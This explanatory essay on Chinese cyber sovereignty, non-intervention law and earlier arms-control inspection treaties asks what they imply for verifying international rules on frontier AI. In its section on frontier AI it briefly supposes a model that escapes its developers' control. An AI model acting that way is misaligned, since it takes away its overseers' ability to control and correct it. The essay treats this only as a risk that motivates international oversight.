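# Chinese cyber sovereignty, Global South non-interference and the design of international AI rules

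## What sovereignty, non-interference and verification mean

China's government holds that each state has supreme authority over the computer networks, data and online activity within its jurisdiction, and an equal say in international cyber rules. It calls this principle cyber sovereignty, and holds that each state may likewise govern its own artificial intelligence (AI) without outside interference. Many governments of the Global South, a loose label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, make overlapping requests for non-interference, an equal say in the rules that affect them, and access to the technology. They do not form a bloc, and their positions differ.

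Governments and researchers have been debating international rules for the most capable AI systems. A rule between states is of little use if nobody can tell whether the parties follow it, and checking may mean looking inside another country's laboratories and data centres. Lawyers and diplomats define interference differently, so they may disagree about whether such checks count as interference, and most of the vocabulary they use is far older than AI.

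### Sovereign equality and domestic jurisdiction

Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 founds the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". *Sovereign equality*, by Koskenniemi and Kari, describes the traditional view that a state is by definition sovereign, that sovereignty means no other entity ranks above the state, and that all states are therefore equal because none is subordinate to another. This is equality of legal standing, and the drafters of the Charter combined it with marked inequality of power. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, but Security Council decisions on anything beyond procedure need the agreement of the five permanent members, including China. China therefore has a veto that Kenya and Brazil lack when it asks for sovereign equality in AI rules.

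Article 2(7) of the UN Charter protects domestic jurisdiction, the area that a state governs by itself. Under it, the Charter does not authorise the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", or require members to submit such matters to settlement under the Charter. The article applies only to the UN and does not cover what one state may do to another. It also does not limit enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which allows the Security Council to identify a threat to the peace and respond with sanctions or force. The Council could in principle treat a dangerous AI project as such a threat, but the United States and China, home to the leading AI companies, could each veto the decision.

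What counts as a domestic matter also changes. A state that signs a treaty on a subject takes on duties under it, and can no longer answer every complaint by calling the subject an internal affair.

### The legal rule: non-intervention

A separate rule, non-intervention, governs relations between states. Its best-known statement is the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970), usually shortened to the Friendly Relations Declaration. The declaration bars states, alone or in groups, from intervening directly or indirectly in another state's internal or external affairs, and from using economic or political measures to coerce a state into subordinating the exercise of its sovereign rights.

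The same declaration has passages that a supporter of inspections could quote. States have a duty to co-operate whatever their political systems, and they are to negotiate a treaty on general disarmament "under effective international control". A state can freely accept a procedure for settling disputes without contradicting sovereign equality. The Assembly also listed good-faith compliance with international obligations as an element of sovereign equality.

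An Assembly declaration does not by itself bind states. Non-intervention binds them because it is also customary law, a general practice that states follow in the belief that the law requires it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, confirmed this in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment. Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming the contras, a rebel force, and for laying mines in Nicaraguan ports. The judges found the principle "part and parcel of customary international law", though they conceded that the Charter does not spell it out and that breaches are not rare. They noted that the United States had called a similar 1965 declaration only a statement of political intention, but had not said this about the 1970 declaration.

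The judgment set the test that lawyers still use. To be unlawful, an intervention must concern a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its political or economic system or its foreign policy. It must also use coercion, which the Court called the "very essence" of the wrong.

Suppose one government wants another to open its AI laboratories to inspectors. Publishing a critical report would not be coercion, but arming rebels until the other government gives in plainly would be. Economic pressure is harder to classify. The Court held that a state need not continue trading longer than it sees fit unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it, so refusing to sell advanced chips breaks no general duty to trade. It is much less clear whether the same refusal becomes coercion when it comes with a political demand. The law professor Craig Forcese calls coercion an uncertain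 concept that may extend to covert efforts to manipulate an election. Wu, in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, objects that the usual doctrine leaves too much room for political and economic intervention, and wants stricter scrutiny even of "paternalistic" interference, which claims to benefit the target. Pressure on a country to make its AI safer could fit that description.

The judges in the same judgment also recalled the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which bears more directly on inspection. Britain had claimed a right to enter Albanian waters to collect evidence for an international tribunal. The Court rejected the claim, partly because such a right "would be reserved for the most powerful States". So even a well-founded suspicion gives no state a general right to enter another's territory and inspect. In 1986 the Court also found no rules limiting a state's armaments except those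 the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. By analogy, a state that has signed nothing on AI would face no such limit on the models it may train, though the Court did not consider such technology.

### The political norm: non-interference

Non-interference is broader. In 1981 the UN General Assembly adopted a *Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention and Interference in the Internal Affairs of States*, and many of the duties it lists do not depend on coercion. Under the declaration, states have a duty not to use hostile propaganda to interfere in another state's affairs, exploit or distort human rights issues to exert pressure, or use multinational companies under their control to exert political pressure. States and peoples may develop their own information systems and mass media without interference, which is similar to what China later claimed for the internet. States also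 have a right and a duty to take part in solving international issues "on the basis of equality".

Chinese leaders use the word in this broad sense. *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention* cites the demand that the United States and others "stop interfering in China's internal affairs", and a speech by President Xi Jinping for the seventieth anniversary of the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which include mutual non-interference. Xi credited the principles with helping developing countries to co-operate and grow stronger. Western governments complain of interference too. Forcese starts from their concern about reported Chinese efforts to influence elections and about unauthorised Chinese "police stations" abroad, and he stresses that interference becomes unlawful intervention only where there is coercion. (Running a police post on foreign soil without permission can break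 a separate rule of sovereignty.)

Some lawyers argue that the law does not distinguish interference from intervention, and that the test is whether the state consented. Under the mainstream view and the *Nicaragua* judgment, coercion remains central. In talks on AI rules, a government that objects to "interference" may therefore be alleging a breach of law or voicing a political grievance about criticism, conditions on aid or unequal treatment. A negotiator would answer the two differently. The narrow rule and the broad norm do overlap on activity in a state's territory without its consent. In 1981 the General Assembly condemned such activity, whether economic, political or military.

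### Why a state can agree to inspection

The leading case on consent concerns the *Wimbledon*, an English steamship chartered by a French company. In March 1921 it arrived at Germany's Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for the Polish naval base at Danzig. Poland and Russia had been at war, Germany was neutral, and the canal's director turned the ship away under German neutrality orders. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required the canal to stay open to the ships of all nations at peace with Germany. Germany argued that it could not have signed away its neutrality in advance, because neutrality was an essential part of its sovereignty.

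In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected the argument that a state abandons its sovereignty when it accepts a treaty obligation. The judges reasoned that the obligation restricts how the state uses its sovereign rights, but that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

The case concerned passage through a canal, so applying it to inspectors requires a small inference. A state that agrees to admit inspectors likewise promises to use its control over its borders in a certain way. The International Court of Justice went at least as far in 1986, when it saw no obstacle to a state binding itself by agreement even on how it holds elections. A government can still refuse to sign, or object that the terms are too intrusive or one-sided, but it cannot easily argue that sovereignty forbids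 it to accept any inspection clause.

The wording of the clause then matters because, where a limit on sovereignty was in doubt, the Permanent Court allowed it to be read narrowly in favour of the state it binds, though never in a way that contradicts the plain terms. An AI treaty that promised "appropriate access" would leave the host state plenty of room to keep inspectors out of the server hall.

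There must also be a legally binding promise. In 1979, Nicaragua's new rulers told the Organization of American States that they planned to hold free elections. The International Court of Justice later found that this was a political pledge with no legal force. It added that even a binding promise would have been owed to the organisation, and that only the organisation, not the United States, could have monitored it. Much of what governments have signed on AI is also political rather than legally binding.

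In the *Wimbledon* case, the judges enforced the Treaty of Versailles against Germany even though the victors of the First World War had dictated its terms. Formal consent determines whether an obligation exists, but it does little to satisfy a government that feels it had no real choice. That complaint is common among states that join after others have written the rules.

### Who writes the rules

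Diplomats distinguish multilateral governance, in which states alone make the rules, from multistakeholder governance, in which states share the work with companies, experts and civil groups. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) uses a more exact academic definition of multilateralism from the political scientist John Ruggie, in which three or more states co-ordinate their relations under general principles that set proper conduct for a whole class of actions, so a one-off deal between two powers does not qualify.

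The contrast is less sharp for AI than the labels suggest. Natorski followed debates in the UN system and at summits on military AI until mid-2025. He found that many companies and civil society groups took part, but states kept the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating commitments and carrying them out. Most of these commitments were soft law, which is not legally binding. He also found that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant initiatives. Limiting a process to states therefore does not ensure that most states take part.

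### Why frontier AI, and why compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The case for international rules on it rests on harms that cross borders, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that escapes its developers' control. No country can protect itself from these harms by regulating only its own companies, and a country that restrains its companies may fear that a rival will not do the same. The declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, which Natorski quotes, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sceptics doubt how likely such harm is, or suspect that those ahead in AI would use safety rules to keep their lead. Natorski cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Some writers take the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear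 sites, as their model.

Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but an AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy undetected. Most proposals would therefore have inspectors check compute, the processing used to train or run AI. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that need a great deal of power and cooling. Inspectors can count the chips and find the data centres. However, compute is a rough proxy for danger, because better methods can produce the same ability with less compute, and running a finished model takes far less than training it.

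### The kinds of check

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check each other's compliance. It is intrusive to the extent that it reveals or controls more inside another state than is needed to test compliance. Five kinds of check recur in this field, and they run roughly from least to most intrusive.

In a declaration, a state reports where its large data centres are, how many chips they hold and which large training runs it plans. No inspectors enter, so outsiders cannot be sure that the list is complete.

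Outside observers can check such reports without entering the country, using satellite images, trade records or signs of heavy power use, and they need little co-operation from the host. A state's sovereignty covers its airspace but not outer space, so a surveillance aircraft needs permission to fly over a data centre and a satellite does not. From above, however, a data centre that trains a weapons model looks much like one that serves a shopping site.

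Monitoring devices stay on the premises. They may be seals, cameras, power meters or chip functions that record how much work the chips do. The host has to agree to them and will want to know what else they can record or switch off.

During site visits, foreign or international inspectors enter the site in person. Routine visits follow a schedule, while challenge inspections take place at short notice in response to a suspected violation. Governments resist challenge inspections more because the inspectors choose the location.

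Verification goes furthest when inspectors have access to the models themselves. They can question a model to test what it can do, or examine its training records or its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. This is the most direct way to check whether a model is dangerous, but it may also expose trade secrets and military uses, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

The order can change depending on the details. For example, a two-hour visit to count chips may reveal less than a meter that reports every minute for years.

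### Five questions for any design

An AI arrangement can use any mix of these checks, but governments that care about sovereignty will consider more than the techniques it uses. Five questions help identify what they are likely to accept or dispute.

1. Who makes the rule? It may be all states, a small group of them, or a body in which companies also have a voice.
2. Who checks? An international organisation acting under a treaty stands on firmer legal ground than a rival power acting on its own suspicion.
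3. What do they see? The answer may be a number on a form, a building, or the model itself.
4. Does the rule bind everyone alike? A limit that applies only to newcomers, or that a few states can veto, keeps the form of sovereign equality and little of its substance.
5. What do members get in return? For a country with no frontier developer of its own, a promise not to build one costs little and brings little, and it may ask for compute, training or access to models before it lets anyone in.

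## What China and developing countries accepted in earlier inspection treaties, 1954 to 2010

Governments faced the same five questions when negotiating nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. China and many developing countries had by then committed themselves to non-interference, so their decisions to sign or refuse show how much inspection they thought that commitment allowed.

### What non-interference protected

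China and India set out the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence in the preamble to a treaty on traders and pilgrims, the *Agreement Between the People's Republic of China and the Republic of India* (1954). The principles are respect for each other's territory and sovereignty, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. The treaty lists the markets and mountain passes open to traders between India and Tibet. It also allowed each government to open three trade agencies in the other's territory, with agents who could not be arrested while they worked. The two governments therefore agreed to admit each other's officials on equal terms in the same treaty that set out the principle of non-interference.

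In June 1954 the Chinese and Indian prime ministers, Zhou Enlai and Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence for relations among all countries. According to *Panchsheel* (2004), a booklet by India's Ministry of External Affairs, they spoke for new countries that wanted room to consolidate their hard-won independence. Nehru told India's parliament in 1955 that India welcomed friendship and ideas from all sides but reserved the right to choose its own path.

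In April 1955, 29 Asian and African countries met at Bandung in Indonesia and agreed that countries should not interfere in each other's internal affairs, exert pressure on each other, or use defence alliances to serve a big power. By interference they mostly meant colonial rule and pressure from the great powers. In the *Final Communiqué of the Asian-African conference of Bandung* (1955), they supported independence for Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia, and condemned colonial powers for suppressing local languages. Non-interference suited all the governments there, despite their very different politics. Fakhri, in *The Bandung Conference*, distinguishes neutral states such as India and Indonesia, anticommunist ones such as Pakistan and the Philippines, and communist China and North Vietnam.

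In the same communiqué, the delegates called for a ban on nuclear weapons under "effective international control". They also wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up quickly, with adequate Asian and African representation on its executive body. They did not specify what control would involve, and China had no nuclear weapons yet. Still, they evidently saw no contradiction between non-interference and international checks on weapons, provided they had a say in the body that ran the checks.

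The principles did not prevent a border war between their first two signatories, China and India, in 1962. Singh writes in *Three Agreements and Five Principles Between India and China* that the war completely changed the context of the 1954 agreement and left relations frozen for about two decades.

### China in the nuclear test-ban talks

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University, these were the first important talks on a multilateral disarmament treaty in which China took part from beginning to end. Johnson (2009) gives a detailed history in *Unfinished Business*. She reported on the talks for British non-governmental organisations and interviewed several chief negotiators, including China's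 ambassador, Sha Zukang.

China was still testing nuclear weapons at the time. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that Johnson co-founded, reported that China wanted to continue testing and that it helped prevent the talks from concluding before 1996. Some of China's objections may therefore have served to delay a treaty while it kept testing.

Negotiators first had to design a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions. China wanted it to include satellites funded by all members, which would have given countries without good satellites of their own access to satellite data. Most delegations thought this too expensive, and China dropped the proposal. It also later accepted sensors for radioactive gases, which it had at first called costly and of doubtful use.

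The location of the monitoring stations mattered more. In January 1996 Russia asked for extra stations near the test sites of the five recognised nuclear powers. China objected that its site, Lop Nor, was already monitored more closely than the global average, and that verification had to be equal for all. According to Johnson, the United States brokered a solution in which one American station moved from California to Nevada, closer to the American test site, and one in Kazakhstan moved closer to the Chinese border. The move in Kazakhstan did not require China's explicit agreement.

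Developing countries had their own complaint about the sensors. The United States wanted the treaty's data centre to send out lists of detected events and leave the interpretation to each government, but few governments had the experts or computers to do that. Most delegations argued that this would shut poorer members out of decisions about compliance, and Germany was the first Western ally to say so in public. The United States eventually accepted a compromise under which the centre would filter the data and give members some technical help.

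The sharpest disputes were over on-site inspections, and the first was about what evidence could be used to request one. The United States wanted to be able to use its own intelligence. China wanted to exclude everything gathered by "national technical means", the treaty term for a state's own satellites and other monitoring systems. Both China and Pakistan said that false American intelligence had harmed them in the past, and Sha accused the United States of acting as a self-appointed world policeman. Many non-aligned countries sympathised with China's position because only a few rich states had such systems.

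China lost most of this argument. Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a state may base an inspection request on data from the international sensors, its own technical information, or both. Its own information must have been obtained in line with generally recognised principles of international law, which the negotiators understood to exclude espionage. According to the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026), one of Sha's stated disappointments was that the treaty put national intelligence on a par with the international sensors.

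China had more success on the voting rule for inspections. Negotiators could choose a "red light" procedure, in which an inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council votes to stop it, or a "green light" procedure, in which it needs the Council's approval. The chair of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed approval by a simple majority, or 26 of the Council's 51 members. China feared that the United States and its allies could outvote it, so it demanded two thirds, or 34, and said it could not sign otherwise. After bilateral talks with the United States, the figure became 30, halfway between the two. Johnson calls this the only substantive amendment to the chair's final text. As a result, 22 members can prevent an inspection by voting against it or abstaining.

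The treaty contains further protections for a state under suspicion:

- Inspectors start with the least intrusive methods wherever possible, and may look only for facts about a nuclear explosion.
- The state may shield sensitive sites and information that have nothing to do with the treaty, though it must then try to show its compliance in some other way.
- It may refuse an observer whom the accusing state wants to send along.
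- If the Council finds a request abusive, it can suspend the accuser's right to ask for inspections, according to the copy of the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation created to run the treaty.

Other states wanted such limits too. Israel, a close American ally, also pressed for a two-thirds vote and proposed letting states exempt sensitive facilities altogether, because it feared that its neighbours would use inspections to get into its nuclear site at Dimona. Russia also worried about intrusion.

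China also benefited from negotiations that were much less equal than the treaty they produced. Developing countries held some posts. An Egyptian ambassador chaired the working group on legal issues and a Moroccan led consultations on who would sit on the Council, according to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that hosted the talks. But the five nuclear powers, including China, made deals with each other on verification. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how the preamble became one of the few parts that states without nuclear weapons still hoped to influence.

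China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 but has not ratified it. The treaty is not yet in force because 44 named countries must all ratify it first, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China has still built monitoring stations, and in October 2025 the state-run Global Times (2025) reported that the head of the treaty organisation had handed over the certificate for one in Kunming. China has therefore accepted monitoring instruments on its soil, but it has accepted foreign inspectors under this treaty only on paper, since nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty is in force.

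### Chemical weapons: a stricter rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans a whole class of weapons for all members. CBW Magazine (2013) counted 190 members, with about 98 per cent of the world's population. China signed in 1993 and ratified in 1997. Members declare relevant sites, including commercial chemical plants, and accept routine inspections. The Denver Journal of International Law & Policy reports more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries over seventeen years.

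Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention go further than anything in the test ban. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets a member request an inspection of any facility or location in another member state, which may get as little as 12 hours' notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members, or 31 of 41, vote to stop it because they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Under the test ban, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour before it can start.

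China had wanted weaker inspections than these. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", apparently without expecting the Soviet Union to agree. When the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed, American intelligence agencies and defence officials became alarmed, and in July 1991 the United States proposed a slow and much weaker procedure. According to Johnson, most American allies opposed it, while China, India, Iran and Pakistan cautiously approved. The discovery after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had deceived nuclear inspectors then persuaded most governments to support strong inspection powers. Australia and Britain worked out a compromise with "managed access", which lets the inspected country protect secrets unrelated to the convention.

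China's reasons for accepting the stricter version are less well documented than its conduct in the test-ban talks, but several conditions were different. The duties were equal, as the United States and Russia also had to destroy their chemical weapons. An inspected country could protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Members may not sell the most dangerous chemicals to countries outside the convention, so a large chemical exporter had good reason to join. The convention also obliges Japan to destroy the many chemical shells its forces left in China during the Second World War.

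China had agreed to let inspectors go anywhere at short notice in a challenge inspection, but no member had requested one by 2010, so China's compliance had not been tested.

### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 openly gives its members unequal duties. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. Many developing countries have complained ever since that the treaty divides states into two classes, and that the nuclear powers enforce other members' duties more eagerly than they fulfil their own.

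China made the same complaint for years, although it is one of the five privileged states. It joined in 1992. Under its voluntary offer agreement with the IAEA, China lists civilian sites and the agency may choose which of them to inspect. In 1998 China signed an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider information than ordinary safeguards, and in 2002 it became the first of the five to bring one into force. But the Chinese protocol mainly requires China to report its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. This helps the agency find secret programmes elsewhere but reveals little about China's own arsenal. The IAEA was not asking for more, since nuclear powers have no duty to open their weapons sites.

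India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it made the division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them permanent, and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. It also rejected the test ban, which contained no timetable for nuclear disarmament. After India blocked agreement in Geneva, supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the resolution *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996) by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India particularly resented the clause that made the treaty's entry into force depend on Indian ratification, which it saw as pressure on a sovereign decision. China was among the clause's firmest supporters. CISAC lists the clause as one of two points on which China held out in the later stages of the negotiations, along with the abuse of inspections.

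In the same decade India accepted all the inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention. An Indian legal text on Indian Kanoon, an online legal database, lists the country's obligations, including routine inspections of declared facilities and challenge inspections at short notice of "any facility or location". India declared a stock of chemical weapons and destroyed it by 2009. The convention's inspections were at least as intrusive as those of the test ban, so intrusiveness alone cannot explain why India refused the test ban but joined the convention, which had the same rules for every member.

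India also accepted some nuclear inspection in return for access to nuclear trade. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters lifted their ban on trade with India, and India agreed to put reactors it classed as civilian under IAEA safeguards. It kept its military sites closed to inspectors and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Brazil, Argentina and the regional zones

Brazil and Argentina also rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Later that year both countries agreed to let the IAEA in as well. They joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only afterwards, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Each country seems to have accepted inspection because it could inspect its rival's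 nuclear plants in return.

Brazil still limited what inspectors could see. In 2004 it was preparing to enrich uranium at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, and IAEA inspectors asked to see the centrifuges, the machines that enrich the uranium. Brazil had put screens around them to protect what it described as its own commercial technology. Late that year the two sides agreed that inspectors could track the uranium through the plant without a full view of the machines. Inspectors mainly need to know how much uranium goes in and comes out and how far it has been enriched, and they can measure much of that from outside the screens. With a full view, however, they would also have learned more about what the machines could do.

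Brazil has refused the Additional Protocol outright. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting new nuclear restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament.

Other developing countries wrote nuclear rules of their own. The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Treaty of Pelindaba, opened for signature in 1996 and in force since 2009, does the same for Africa. Members of both accept IAEA safeguards, as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but each treaty also has a regional body. Tlatelolco's is an agency whose conference holds regular sessions every two years, according to the Italian institute IAI. In Africa, a government that suspects a violation can complain to an African commission, which may ask the IAEA to inspect. The nuclear powers also sign protocols promising not to use nuclear weapons against members,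 and China has ratified such protocols for both zones.

### A bargaining position or a fixed limit?

Much of this record supports the view that sovereignty was a bargaining position. In September 1995 China insisted that national intelligence should not be used to support an inspection request, but within a year it signed a treaty that allows this. After saying that it could not sign, it also lowered the number of votes it wanted to require to approve an inspection from 34 to 30. Johnson describes its stand on intelligence as a "textbook example of hostage-taking tactics", meant to stop other developing countries from drifting towards a compromise. China was also flexible about the voting procedure itself, since it accepted the opposite procedure for chemical weapons.

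The case for a fixed limit is that neither China nor India has opened its nuclear weapons sites to international inspectors under any of these treaties. One possible military reason for China's refusal is the small size of its arsenal. Lewis (2004), in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, put China's deployed force at only about 80 warheads, and a state with so few has more to fear from a rival who learns where they are. The United States and Russia have let each other's inspectors into missile bases, but under bilateral treaties that placed matching duties on both. China has never had such a treaty with either country.

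On balance, the record suggests that China and developing countries were willing to accept inspection on some terms, but not of weapons they meant to keep. Developing countries without such weapons accepted more, and cared most about equal duties or reciprocity. China's record is harder to interpret. It demanded equality where it felt weaker than the United States, but accepted inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which favoured it. China seems to have acted more from interest than principle, as most governments do.

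### How far arms control resembles AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest of these precedents to AI. Like AI, chemistry is mostly a civilian industry in private hands, and the same plant can be used for good or harm. Managed access and the screens at Resende show that inspectors can learn something useful while the host hides its designs. AI inspectors could similarly try to count chips or measure their use without seeing a model's weights. A dispute like the one over the test-ban data centre could easily arise, since few developing countries have the specialists to interpret a report on a training run.

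The test ban is a weaker guide to AI inspections because an AI training run emits nothing as distinctive as the seismic waves from an underground explosion, which stations abroad can detect. Monitors in Kazakhstan could watch China's test site at Lop Nor without China's agreement, but a comparable check on a data centre would need far more help from the host. Test-ban inspectors also only have to determine whether a nuclear explosion took place. Governments have no equally clear line between safe and dangerous AI models, which leaves more room to accuse inspectors of using their access to look for secrets.

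The largest difference may be what governments are willing to give up. China agreed to stop nuclear testing only after it had done the tests it wanted, and it agreed to intrusive chemical inspections for weapons it had renounced. But China, the United States and many developing countries all want more frontier AI. Their position on AI is closer to the nuclear powers' position on their own arsenals, where inspectors have had the least access.

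## How China built the doctrine of cyber sovereignty, 2010 to 2022

China's diplomats had argued about sovereignty over territory and weapons in the arms-control talks. In June 2010 the government also claimed sovereignty over the internet, in a policy paper that mainly explained how it ran the internet at home. The government later turned a short passage of that paper into a principle of foreign policy, and passed laws that control what Chinese companies may show foreign officials.

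### From a white paper to a foreign policy

Most of *The Internet in China* (2010), a white paper by China's State Council Information Office, describes progress, such as the 384 million Chinese internet users at the end of 2009. Two sentences in a chapter on security state that the internet within Chinese territory falls under Chinese sovereignty and that others should respect this. The chapter adds that foreigners in China may use the internet but must obey Chinese law. It also lists what nobody may publish, including rumours, "heretical or superstitious ideas" and anything that subverts state power or damages the state's honour. The claim to sovereignty was mostly defensive at this stage, since it was about other countries leaving China's networks alone.

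Xi Jinping put the case for cyber sovereignty to a foreign audience in November 2014, in a message to the first World Internet Conference, which China hosts in Wuzhen. According to Xinhua (2014), the state news agency, he offered to work with other countries to "respect sovereignty on the Internet" and to build a system of "multilateralism, democracy and transparency". Tai and Zhu (2022) recount in *A historical explanation of Chinese cybersovereignty* that, in the middle of the night before the closing ceremony, the organisers slipped a declaration under the participants' doors that affirmed every country's internet sovereignty.

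Xi developed the idea at the second conference, in December 2015, before an audience that included the president of Pakistan and the prime ministers of Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (Xi, 2015) sets out four principles. The first is respect for cyber sovereignty, which Xi derived from the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter. He said each country may choose its own path of cyber development, model of regulation and internet policies, and may take part in international governance on an equal footing. He added that no country should seek "cyber hegemony", interfere in others' internal affairs or support cyber activities that undermine their security. The other principles are peace and security, openness and co-operation, and good order, by which he meant that law and moral teaching should accompany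 freedom of expression.

Xi also made five proposals, which were to build internet infrastructure faster, use the internet for cultural exchange, develop the digital economy, protect cyber security and make internet governance fairer. For cyber security, he called for rules that all parties accept, an international convention against terrorism in cyberspace and better legal assistance against cybercrime. For governance, he wanted "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation", which gave companies, technical experts and individuals a role but ruled out decisions by one country or a small group. So in the speech best known for cyber sovereignty, Xi also asked for more international rules, as long as all countries wrote them. *China's Internet Conference* (2015), a blog post from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that most of Xi's ideas were familiar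 but the terrorism convention was new.

The Chinese government's *International Strategy of Cooperation on Cyberspace* (2017) repeated much of the speech and defined the claim of government authority more precisely. Under the strategy, governments have jurisdiction over the information technology, resources and activities in their territories, and may make laws about them "with no foreign interference". Companies and civil groups take part in governance, but governments lead on public policy and security. The strategy also opposes any country using its technological advantage to undermine the security of another's supply chain. China could raise the same objection to limits on advanced chips. In the same document, the government announced that it would speed up the development of its cyber force.

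By 2023 Xi was claiming "widespread international recognition" for his principles and proposals, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Xi Jinping Delivers a Video Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2023). A year earlier, Tai and Zhu had judged the campaign "remarkably unsuccessful", though they acknowledged that countries with a traditional, absolute idea of sovereignty were more receptive.

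### Where the doctrine came from

Tai and Zhu thought that China's political system did not explain why officials chose the word sovereignty, or why they used it so loosely. Foreign commentators usually explain cyber sovereignty that way, since a one-party state has obvious reasons to control the internet. Tai and Zhu surveyed government documents, academic journals and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. "Cyber sovereignty" did not appear in the newspaper's print edition between 2000 and 2011. It appeared 44 times in 2016, and only 13 times in 2019.

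The meaning of cyber sovereignty depended on who was using the term. Writers with ties to the army meant defence against online threats, while those from the foreign ministry meant equality in the bodies that run the internet. Others used it for independence from foreign technology, for blocking harmful information and even for the free flow of data. China began promoting the idea abroad in 2014 under Lu Wei, the first head of its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. After he left the post in 2016, the *People's Daily* archive contains no mention of the term for 15 months, though Tai and Zhu warn that censors may have removed articles later.

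Tai and Zhu begin their explanation in the mid-nineteenth century, when the idea of sovereignty reached China. This was the start of what Chinese governments call the century of humiliation, in which Western powers and later Japan imposed unequal treaties. China lost territory, control over its tariffs and legal authority over many foreigners on its soil. Its republican and communist governments both promised to recover this sovereignty, so the word has an emotional force in Chinese politics that it lacks in most Western countries. Officials attach it to subjects where they see a foreign threat, and have spoken of educational, cultural and currency sovereignty. Tai and Zhu call this "compound sovereignty". It lets the state reassert its authority over a subject and then gain legitimacy at home for defending the nation.

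In January 2010 the American secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, made internet freedom a priority of US foreign policy and criticised China by name for censorship. The *People's Daily* first called this American hegemony. The white paper's claim to sovereignty followed in June. The paper does not mention Clinton, so its connection to her criticism is an inference, but it defends several practices she had attacked. Chinese writers later quoted her as wanting information to flow free from state sovereignty, which she had not said.

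This account explains the timing and the vagueness well. It is less useful for predicting what China would accept in a negotiation, because Tai and Zhu studied what officials and scholars wrote rather than foreign-policy conduct. They also accept that an authoritarian government can use the doctrine for its own purposes, so the historical and political explanations are compatible. The history suggests one difficulty for AI inspections. Foreign officials with legal powers on Chinese soil were among the main grievances of the treaty era, and a Chinese government that admitted AI inspectors would have to show its public that the terms were equal.

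### What the doctrine claims

Tai and Zhu found no official definition of cyber sovereignty. The closest substitute is a paper that Chinese universities and research institutes have revised three times. The China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, Wuhan University and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences produced the first version, *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, in 2019. Eleven institutions produced the fourth in 2023.

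In that latest version, Wuhan University's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* defines the principle as a state's "internal supremacy and external independence" over the cyber infrastructure, entities, behaviour, data and information in its territory. Applied to AI, the definition would cover a data centre, the company that runs it, a training run and the records of that run. A state has four groups of rights:

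- Under *independence*, it chooses its own cyber policies without outside interference.
- Under *equality*, it helps to write international rules on the same footing as others.
- Under *jurisdiction*, it makes laws for cyberspace in its territory, administers them and judges cases.
- Under *cyber-defence*, it may protect itself from outside attack by lawful and reasonable measures.

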